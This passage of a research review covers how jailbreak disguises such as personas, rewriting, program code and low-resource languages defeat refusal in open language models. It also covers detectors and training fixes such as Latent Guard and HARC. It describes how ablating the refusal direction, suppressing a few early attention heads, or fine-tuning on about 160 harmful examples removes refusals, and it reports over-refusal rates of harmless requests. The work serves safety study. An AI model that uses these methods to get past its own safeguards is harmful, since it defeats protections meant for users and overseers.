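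In an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) put more emphasis on the loss of the harm signal. They tested 25 types of disguise on four open chat models, using 352 harmful requests. To build their harm direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of its words, which reduces the risk that the direction tracks violent vocabulary. Most of the effective disguises lowered the harm signal substantially, though much less in one of the four models.

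However, the size of the drop didn't predict how well a disguise worked. One persona disguise got harmful answers from Qwen1.5 14B for 97% of requests while lowering the harm signal comparatively little. The disguises that lowered it most, which hid the request among other writing tasks, were not the most successful. Ball and colleagues suggest that disguises may also work in ways other than reducing the harm signal.

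Where Ball and colleagues measured the signal probably matters too. They read it at the marker that ends the user's instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found the model's decision to refuse, so some of the drop could have been a drop in refusal. To address this, they repeated the measurement with an average over all the tokens of the request. The drop shrank in three of the four models but did not disappear.

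They also found that different disguises have something in common. For each disguise, they computed the average change in hidden states between the plain and disguised versions of a request. They then subtracted one disguise's average change from the hidden states while the model processed requests in other disguises, all of which had previously succeeded. The success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less on average, while subtracting a random vector left it at 57–71%. The common element could be a weakened refusal signal, which would fit what Zhao and colleagues later found.

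Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. Attention heads are the components of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The study kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered when disguised, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 out of about 10,000 attempts. The researchers then traced the refusal direction back from the middle layers to find which heads contribute to it.

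Disguising a request suppressed about 20 attention heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of these heads by hand on undisguised harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 0% to 95% on Llama-3 and to 82% on Llama-2. Suppressing around 20 random heads raised it to only 4% on Llama-3 and 10% on Llama-2. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mainly in layers 5 to 12, became more active when the request was disguised. In Llama-3, these layers are nearly the same ones that Li, Yao and colleagues identified as the model's safety layers.

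Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks get around the network's safety signals without erasing them. The experiment on the early heads is good causal evidence that suppressing a few components is enough to prevent refusal. The evidence that the later heads represent harm is weaker. Yin and colleagues picked these heads because disguises made them more active, but the increase came mostly from the words of the disguise. The two groups of heads responded similarly to the harmful request itself, so the later heads may be partly detecting that a prompt looks like an attack. The analysis also left out attacks written as program code, though it included suffixes, rewriting and long lists of examples.

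### Program code looks harmless until the answer begins

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three types of disguise, including the code wrapping that Ren, Gao and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They used Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, and built the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama, the harm and refusal directions were most similar at around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the late layers, so they compared the disguises at layer 27:

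| Type of disguise | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Both strong, as in openly harmful answers |
| Rewriting | Below zero | Active | Both strong, as in openly harmful answers |
| Program code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

The persona disguise fits the idea that the model recognises harm but fails to route that recognition to a refusal. Rewriting is harder to explain, because the model should refuse a request when its refusal signal is active. Chua and colleagues suggest that the harm signal falls below zero because a rewritten request resembles educational material, but this doesn't explain why the model complied despite the refusal signal. Perhaps the signal was too weak, or refusal also depends on something a single direction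 doesn't capture.

For these two disguises, Qwen instead had moderate to high values on both directions at the layer Chua and colleagues plotted. The result was clearest for program code, where harmful requests overlapped with harmless ones in both models. In Llama, the harm signal for requests written as code stayed near zero at every depth, so the signal was not being lost in the late layers after appearing in the middle ones.

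This is surprising, because Wu, Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3's middle layers often represent what ordinary code is about to do. A network can apparently do that without detecting that a request inside code is harmful. The weapon request that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku may be a similar case, because the network had represented the separate ideas but had not combined them into a harmful request.

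Part of the harm signal returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues measured this with new directions built from the first 32 tokens of the answer. They built the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. To get harmful answers from models that would otherwise have refused, they removed the original refusal direction. Answers to code-wrapped requests differed from harmless answers along the new harm direction, though the signal was weaker than for the other disguises. They measured each disguise at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

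An answer usually states harmful content more openly than a disguised request does, which would explain why the network detects more of it while answering. But by then the model has already begun to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which may explain why a later signal rarely stops the answer.

It is therefore reasonable to say that "the model knew it was harmful" when a persona disguise succeeds against Llama, and when some of the disguises that Zhao and colleagues tested succeed. The claim fails for program code, at least until the answer begins. This conclusion depends on directions derived from ordinary language, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless code might find a signal that they miss. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the harm direction may partly reflect differences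 in style.

### A detector built on the harm signal

If the harm signal survives when refusal fails, developers could monitor it directly. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a request's hidden states at its last token with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. In the form that Mishra and colleagues give, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[\cos\big(h_l(x), \mu_l^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x), \mu_l^{-}\big)\right]$$

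where $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ out of $L$, and $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ are the harmful and harmless averages. The detector flags a request when the score is zero or more.

Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also barely changed after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

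Mishra and colleagues got much worse results when they tested Latent Guard on 2,248 requests, with harmful ones reworded to look harmless and harmless ones reworded to look harmful. Its AUROC was 62% in the median model, and 65% after they gave it 2,000 training examples of each kind. A simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs appear reached 75% with the same examples. At equal false-alarm rates, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32%. Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard on every model.

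Most of the weakness seems to come from how Latent Guard uses the hidden states. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind reached an AUROC of 81%. On requests with persuasive framing, it beat a comparable text-only classifier by 11 percentage points, so the hidden states contained useful information about harm. But at equal false-alarm rates, the probe caught only about as many harmful requests as the models refused.

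Reading Latent Guard's score at the last marker instead raised its catch rate to 44%, but the score there largely followed the model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues found no layer at which the score was both independent of that decision and better than the model's refusals. The signal at the end of the request is therefore a more independent check on the model, but in this form it isn't accurate enough to replace refusal. Latent Guard would probably do worse on program code, where Chua and colleagues found almost no harm signal at the token it normally reads.

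### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues tried to repair routing by training models so that the harm and refusal signals become active on the same requests. Their method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), trains a small set of added weights, equal to about 1% of Llama-3.1 8B's parameters. For each training request, $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token of the request and the harm direction. $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding value for the refusal direction at the marker before the answer. The training minimises

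$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m$ set to 0.5. A harmful request is penalised until both values reach 0.5, and a harmless one whenever either value is above zero. The formulas don't link the two signals directly, but training both to rise on the same requests brings the directions closer together. HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm signal appears only there. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

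HARC applies the penalties at up to four layers where the harm and refusal directions are well separated and each direction still matches its counterpart in the answer. These were layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, far above the middle layers, where representations of different languages are most alike. Chua and colleagues recomputed the directions every 200 training steps because training changes the hidden states that define them.

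The researchers tested HARC on four types of disguise, with 100 requests each. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this an attack success rate, but a score of 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of the attacks succeeded. The table gives results before and after training, including the share of harmless requests from the XSTest and CoCoNot test sets that the models refused.

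| Model | Rewriting | Persuasion | Fiction | Program code | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
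| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.605 → 0.047 | 0.647 → 0.095 | 0.208 → 0.013 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

HARC nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests disguised in several ways, but it helped much less when requests were written as code. After training, the smaller models generally refused fewer harmless requests, while the larger ones refused more. On CoCoNot, Qwen 72B's refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1 in 37 to about 1 in 7. General ability changed little in any of the four models.

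Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse on code. It raised the code score to 0.455 in the smaller Llama and 0.505 in the smaller Qwen, even though it sharply reduced harmful answers to requests disguised in other ways. It also more than doubled refusals of harmless XSTest requests. Training a model to refuse more often therefore didn't teach it to recognise harmful requests in code.

Chua and colleagues lowered the smaller Llama's code score to 0.060 by following HARC with a second round of training, in which the model learned to prefer the safer of two answers. Its refusal rate on harmless CoCoNot requests then rose to 19.5%. The same combination lowered Qwen 7B's code score to 0.190 but made the model more vulnerable to the other three disguises than HARC alone did. HARC also gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model, since training on about 160 harmful examples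 was enough to undo it.

Chua and colleagues argue that HARC struggles with code because it can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. They added the penalties on the answer partly to catch requests whose harm signal appears late, and this may have helped in Llama. Llama's code score was 0.220 with penalties on the answer alone and 0.270 with penalties on the request alone. Qwen scored 0.330 with penalties on the answer alone and 0.270 with penalties on the request alone. In each model, using both gave a slightly higher score than either alone, but with only 100 requests, some of these differences may be noise.

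They suggest including requests disguised as program code or in other ways among the examples used to compute the directions. That might give HARC a signal to strengthen, if the network represents harm in code at all.

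## One refusal direction across fourteen languages

Llama shows almost no harm signal when a harmful request is written as program code. Requests in another language look easier, because a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states in the middle layers. Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction that controls refusal, but only in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 languages to see whether a model uses the same direction to refuse in all of them or has a separate mechanism for each.

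They built a dataset called PolyRefuse by putting Arditi and colleagues' English prompts through Google Translate. The 13 other languages are German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each language has the same 572 harmful test requests. To check the translations, they translated the prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original. Ten languages scored between 82 and 91 out of 100, and Yoruba scored 72.

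They measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. WildGuard, an open chat moderation model, judged each answer after it was translated into English. Compliance is a looser measure than attack success, because a model can accept a request and still write something harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted a request for a campaign to shame overweight people but wrote a body-positivity campaign.

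| Language | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |
| The other seven | 2.3–9.1% | 8.7–16.3% | 1.0–3.8% |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model refuses reliably in it. Yoruba is the one language in the set that clearly doesn't meet this standard, and it is also the only one with very little text and few language tools.

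### Removing and adding the direction

Wang and colleagues repeated Arditi and colleagues' procedure in each language, again with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. To find the direction whose removal most reduced refusal, they used a refusal score based on the first token of the answer:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}$$

$P_R$ is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal in that language, such as "Ich" in German. The score is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with one of them.

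Removing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every safety-aligned language, in models from four families. This is a causal test, because if a model refused Thai requests through a separate mechanism, those refusals should have remained. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to near or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, although Llama complied with a quarter or more of the harmful requests in Japanese and Korean before any direction was removed.

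Damage to the model doesn't explain this. Removing the English direction from Llama cut refusals of harmful English requests from 99% to 2%, but only lowered its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing either of two other difference-of-means vectors, taken from different positions in the network, lowered the MMLU score more, yet Llama still refused 100% of the requests in one case and 55% in the other.

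*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found a less uniform effect across languages. It tested versions of Llama from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Harmful answers became far more common in all 12 European languages, but the smaller model gave them to 75% of English requests and only 26% of German ones, and the larger model to 81% and 50%. The German requests may have drawn milder answers, because the prompts were not translations of each other and the study counted harmful answers instead of all non-refusals. Some of the German refusals could also depend on something the removal left in place.

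Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 57% to 28% in Yoruba. Removing the direction instead raised compliance in Yoruba to 87%, so the refusals Gemma made in Yoruba before either change depended largely on a direction computed from English. A direction computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

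There is some evidence that this extends to a different kind of model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the best steering vectors for English and Chinese came from nearby layers and tokens.

### Parallel directions, weaker separation

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction of one language with the difference of means in other languages. The cosine similarity was high, so the directions were nearly parallel. It peaked around layer 12 of 32 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma.

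Wang and colleagues argue that refusal fails more often outside English, even with parallel directions, because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and is higher when the groups are tight and well separated. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Chinese and Thai. In plots of the hidden states, the harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused.

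But the silhouette score doesn't explain the failures in Yoruba. Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, better than its 0.22 in German, but complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to how tightly the harmful Yoruba requests cluster, which raises the score even when the cluster is not far from the harmless one. The score covers every dimension of the hidden states, whereas refusal depends on how far a request lies along a single direction.

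A further test shows that this position affects whether a model complies. In each of six languages, not including Yoruba, Wang and colleagues took the average difference in position between harmful requests that a model answered and those it refused. Subtracting this difference from the answered requests cut compliance from 100% to 25% or less in every case. Adding it to the refused requests raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%, depending on the model and language.

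### A worked example in two dimensions

Two languages can share exactly the same refusal direction while refusal works in only one of them. As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. The model refuses whenever the first number is above 2, and the second number only records the language.

| | Average harmless request | Average harmful request | Difference of means |
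|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Second language | (0, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (1.5, 0) |

Both differences point along the first axis, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(4,0)\cdot(1.5,0)}{4 \times 1.5} = \frac{6}{6} = 1$$

The 3 that marks the second language cancels out in the subtraction. The model refuses the harmful English request because 4 is above 2. It answers the harmful second-language request because 1.5 is below 2, even though its hidden state has moved in exactly the right direction.

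Adding 1 along the direction fixes this without teaching the model anything new about the second language. The harmful request moves to (2.5, 3), and the model refuses it. The harmless request moves to (1, 3), and the model still answers it.

The repair works only if the amount added is more than 0.5 and no more than 2. A smaller amount would leave the harmful request unrefused, and a larger one would make the model refuse the harmless request too. This range is 1.5 wide, the same as the gap between the two averages. In a language where the gap was only 0.3, the amount would have to lie between 1.7 and 2. Real requests also scatter around their averages, so with a gap that small there may be no amount that makes the model refuse the harmful requests but not the harmless ones.

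The example also shows that cosine similarity measures whether two directions agree, but not how far harmful requests move along them. Removing the direction doesn't measure that strength either. It sets the first number to zero in both languages, so the model stops refusing in both, however weak the signal was in either.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Yoruba was typical of languages with very little text available, because it was the only one in PolyRefuse. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

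Persian speakers can largely understand Tajik, but it is written in Cyrillic script instead of Arabic. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. The models and judges differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that script matters as well as language.

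High compliance makes the removal test hard to read. If a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing a direction can raise that by at most 8 percentage points. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling by dividing the change in compliance by the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means removing the direction eliminated all remaining refusals, and 0 means it changed nothing. The table gives compliance after removal, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

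| Direction from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

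Even in Bashkir and Tajik, the English direction accounts for most of the refusals that remain. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik account for far fewer. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests, with compliance falling from 87.9% to 72.2%.

Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the possible rise. The corrected values for Bashkir and Tajik requests also call for caution, because so few refusals remained. For Tajik requests, a one-percentage-point change in compliance moves $\Delta$ by about 0.12.

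The model's few refusals in Bashkir depend on the English direction and not on the one computed from Bashkir prompts. This is what one would expect if the model has a single refusal mechanism that Bashkir requests rarely activate. If Bashkir had its own mechanism, the Bashkir direction should have done better in Bashkir.

Adding the English direction lowered compliance in Belarusian from about 24% to 1%. In Bashkir it fell from 88% to 41%, and in Tajik from 92% to 43%, much as in Gemma's Yoruba results. So the shared mechanism is available in both languages, but adding the direction restores only about half of the missing refusals.

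The refusal directions were less parallel across languages than Wang and colleagues had found. At layer 30 of 48, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with it, and the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular. Bashkir matched English better at layers 35 to 40 and Tajik at layers 20 to 25, so comparing languages at a single layer can miss some of what they share. The silhouette scores followed compliance much more closely than in the earlier study. They were 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

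Bad translation could explain part of this. Ivanova, who speaks fluent Russian and has a background in Turkish and Persian, checked the machine translations. Those languages help most with Belarusian and Tajik. Ivanova was least confident in the Bashkir translations, and Bashkir also has the strangest results.

### Less than a tenth of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the strength of the signal directly in four African languages. They translated harmful questions into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question in more natural local phrasing.

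For each language $\ell$, the researchers computed the difference of means $r_\ell$. They then asked how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ it reproduces:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

This measure combines the two things that cosine similarity and removal tests leave apart, since it depends on both the angle between the differences and their relative length. In the invented example the second language would retain 6/16, or 37.5%, all of the loss coming from length. Oppong and colleagues found much lower values at layer 16 for the literal translations:

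| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the difference was about 59% as long as in English. In the other eleven cases, the cosine similarity was between about −0.15 and 0.14, so the directions were barely aligned. Local phrasing gave similar results.

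These numbers probably overstate how different the languages are. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, so any peculiarities of those prompts affect each language's difference similarly. Oppong and colleagues took harmless prompts from unrelated datasets: a collection of safety prompts for English, a corpus of translated sentences for Twi, and general instruction data for the other three. The Twi difference therefore reflects how the harmful questions and the translated sentences differ in topic and style, as well as in harmfulness.

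The same problem weakens another of their findings. The researchers subtracted the same harmless average from the literal and localised versions of the questions, and the resulting differences had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. They take this as a sign that the models represent the shared meaning. But if that average is far from all the harmful questions because of style, the two differences will be nearly parallel whatever the questions mean.

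Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal. In their example, Mistral went along with a Swahili request for a buyer for stolen goods, answering in what they call coherent Swahili. But according to the notes printed beside that example, Mistral failed to understand one version of the request and had limited understanding of the other. The models also repeated themselves, switched languages and produced corrupted Amharic, which suggests that poor comprehension explains much of the failure to refuse. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't steer the models.

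### How far the three studies agree

The clearest agreement is on the effect of adding the English direction, which brings compliance close to zero in languages where refusal already mostly works and roughly halves it in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Oppong and colleagues' low retained shares fit this pattern, because a request that starts further from the threshold needs a larger shift to reach it.

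The researchers disagree about whether refusal directions remain parallel in languages where refusal mostly fails. Wang and colleagues report parallel directions across languages, Ivanova found this only for Belarusian, and Oppong and colleagues found almost no agreement outside one model's Swahili. The way Wang and colleagues selected their training prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Before computing a direction, they discarded every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score, meaning that the model was more likely than not to open its answer with something other than a refusal.

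This filter is a reasonable way to isolate refusal, but each direction then comes only from prompts on which refusal was already likely. The parallel directions show that refused Thai requests differ from harmless ones in much the same way as refused English requests do, but the harmful Thai requests that the models answered may differ from harmless ones in another way. Oppong and colleagues don't describe such a filter, so their averages would include many requests that the models answered.

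The filter may also have made Ivanova's weakest directions unreliable. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If Ivanova's replication kept the filter and the model treated these prompts like the test prompts, only about 30 would have remained in Bashkir and 20 in Tajik, far fewer than the method's 128. A direction averaged from so few prompts could fail because of noise, even if the network represents refusal in Bashkir much as it does in English.

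The three studies therefore provide much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism that produces refusal than for a shared signal that harm is present. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction, describing their refusal analysis as "downstream" of recognising harm. A request may fall short of the refusal threshold because the network detects the harm only weakly, or because it detects the harm but passes too little of that signal to the refusal mechanism.

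### A weak signal or a shifted one

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tried to separate these explanations by extending PolyRefuse to 23 languages. Averaged over Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers computed one direction from the high-resource languages combined and measured how far requests in other languages lay along it. These scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 85% in most languages.

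Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, and the researchers had to add more of the direction before refusals peaked. This closely resembles the invented example, where harmful requests in the second language still score above harmless ones but both fall below the threshold.

They then tried to repair this with a small classifier, calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, which decided whether to add the direction to a request or remove it. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. The method added the same amount in every language, which was often not enough. In Qwen, about two thirds of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had flagged but the model still answered after the addition. Either those requests needed a larger addition, or refusing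 them depends on something besides this direction.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that the high AUROC is misleading. PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in subject and tone, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless prompts and then with harmless XSTest prompts worded like harmful ones. The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B.

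| Language | AUROC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC with similar-sounding harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 99.7% |
| French | 100% | 99.3% |
| Vietnamese | 100% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 100% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

Aya Expanse 8B, a model from another developer, gave a similar pattern, with 54.7% in Amharic. Translation quality doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally close to the originals when Balani and Panda translated them back into English. But they measured closeness by matching strings of characters, which could miss a small error that turns a harmless question into a harmful one. Tokenization may also matter, since Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate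 this from the effect of having little training text.

They also seem to have read the hidden states at the end of the chat template, after the user's request. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there track whether the model will refuse more closely than whether the request is harmful, so some of the drop could come from weaker refusal instead of weaker recognition of harm. Even so, the test shows a limit to the simple repair of adding more of the refusal direction. If Qwen in Amharic can distinguish a question about weapons from one about recipes, but not a dangerous question from a harmless one in similar words, this repair will make it refuse the harmless question too.

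## Harm detected in the middle layers, refusal written in the last ones

Adding the English refusal direction can make a model refuse in Bashkir, so the model is able to refuse in that language. This doesn't explain why the request alone failed to trigger a refusal. To find where the process fails, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traces harmful requests through a single model, from the prompt to the written refusal.

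Kompella and Mahajan chose Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The Indian company Sarvam AI released it on 6 March 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes safety training that covered India-specific risks and attempts to get past refusals. Kompella and Mahajan compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using pairs of closely worded requests, one harmful and one harmless.

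### Mixture-of-experts layers

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller networks in each layer, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the combined output for a token with hidden state $x$ as

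$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} p_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

where $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is expert $e$, $p_e$ is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum covers only the $k$ experts with the highest weights. Sarvam-30B has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except the first has 128 experts, and the router picks six of them for each token. A further "shared" expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 2.4 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

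This design lets researchers check whether a Hindi request and its English original use the same experts, in addition to comparing their hidden states.

### A shared harm signal that is stronger in English

Kompella and Mahajan first trained a probe to identify a prompt's language from its hidden states. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Layer 11, about 60% of the way up the model, is the most language-neutral, although the probe still did much better there than the 17% expected from guessing among six languages.

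They then computed a harm direction for each language. At layer 11, the cosine similarity averaged 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language, so the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all six languages. Wang and colleagues found much the same for refusal directions in safety-aligned languages.

The signal was stronger in English, however. The difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, or 59–67% of the English length. Oppong and colleagues multiply this ratio by the cosine similarity to get the retained share. If the lengths describe layer 11, where the similarity was 0.90, the retained share in the Indian languages is about 53–60%. That is far more than the 10% or less that Oppong and colleagues usually found in African languages, but the signal could still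 be too weak to trigger a refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam-30B's weaker refusals in Indian languages are "not a detection failure". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the model detects harm in these languages but less strongly than in English. The weaker signal could explain some of the missing refusals without any failure in the later layers. Weaker comprehension may also contribute. On the factual questions in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Sarvam-30B scored 48.7% in English and less in every Indian language, down to 33.2% in Tamil.

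The result may not extend to languages that a model has barely learned. *Minionese* trained harm probes on three dense models in 18 languages. The probes had an AUROC of at least 85% from the early layers onwards in all but the lowest-resource group of languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, they fell close to chance in the late layers. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless requests hardly separated at any layer.

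### The best layer for steering

To test whether the harm direction affects refusal, Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests in Indian languages that Sarvam-30B had answered. They added the direction at layer 10 each time the model generated a token, at about 27% of the size of a typical hidden state. This turned 65% of the answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. Adding the harm direction in the same way made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

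The difference between 65% and 4% is good evidence that the model still distinguished the two kinds of request. Both received the same push, so the harmful ones must have started closer to refusal. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Removing features that are active only on harmful prompts eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts did not make the model refuse.

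Kompella and Mahajan then repeated the experiment at other layers with the same steering strength. Steering turned 87% of the answers into refusals at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They infer that whether the model refuses or answers is determined around layer 11 or 12.

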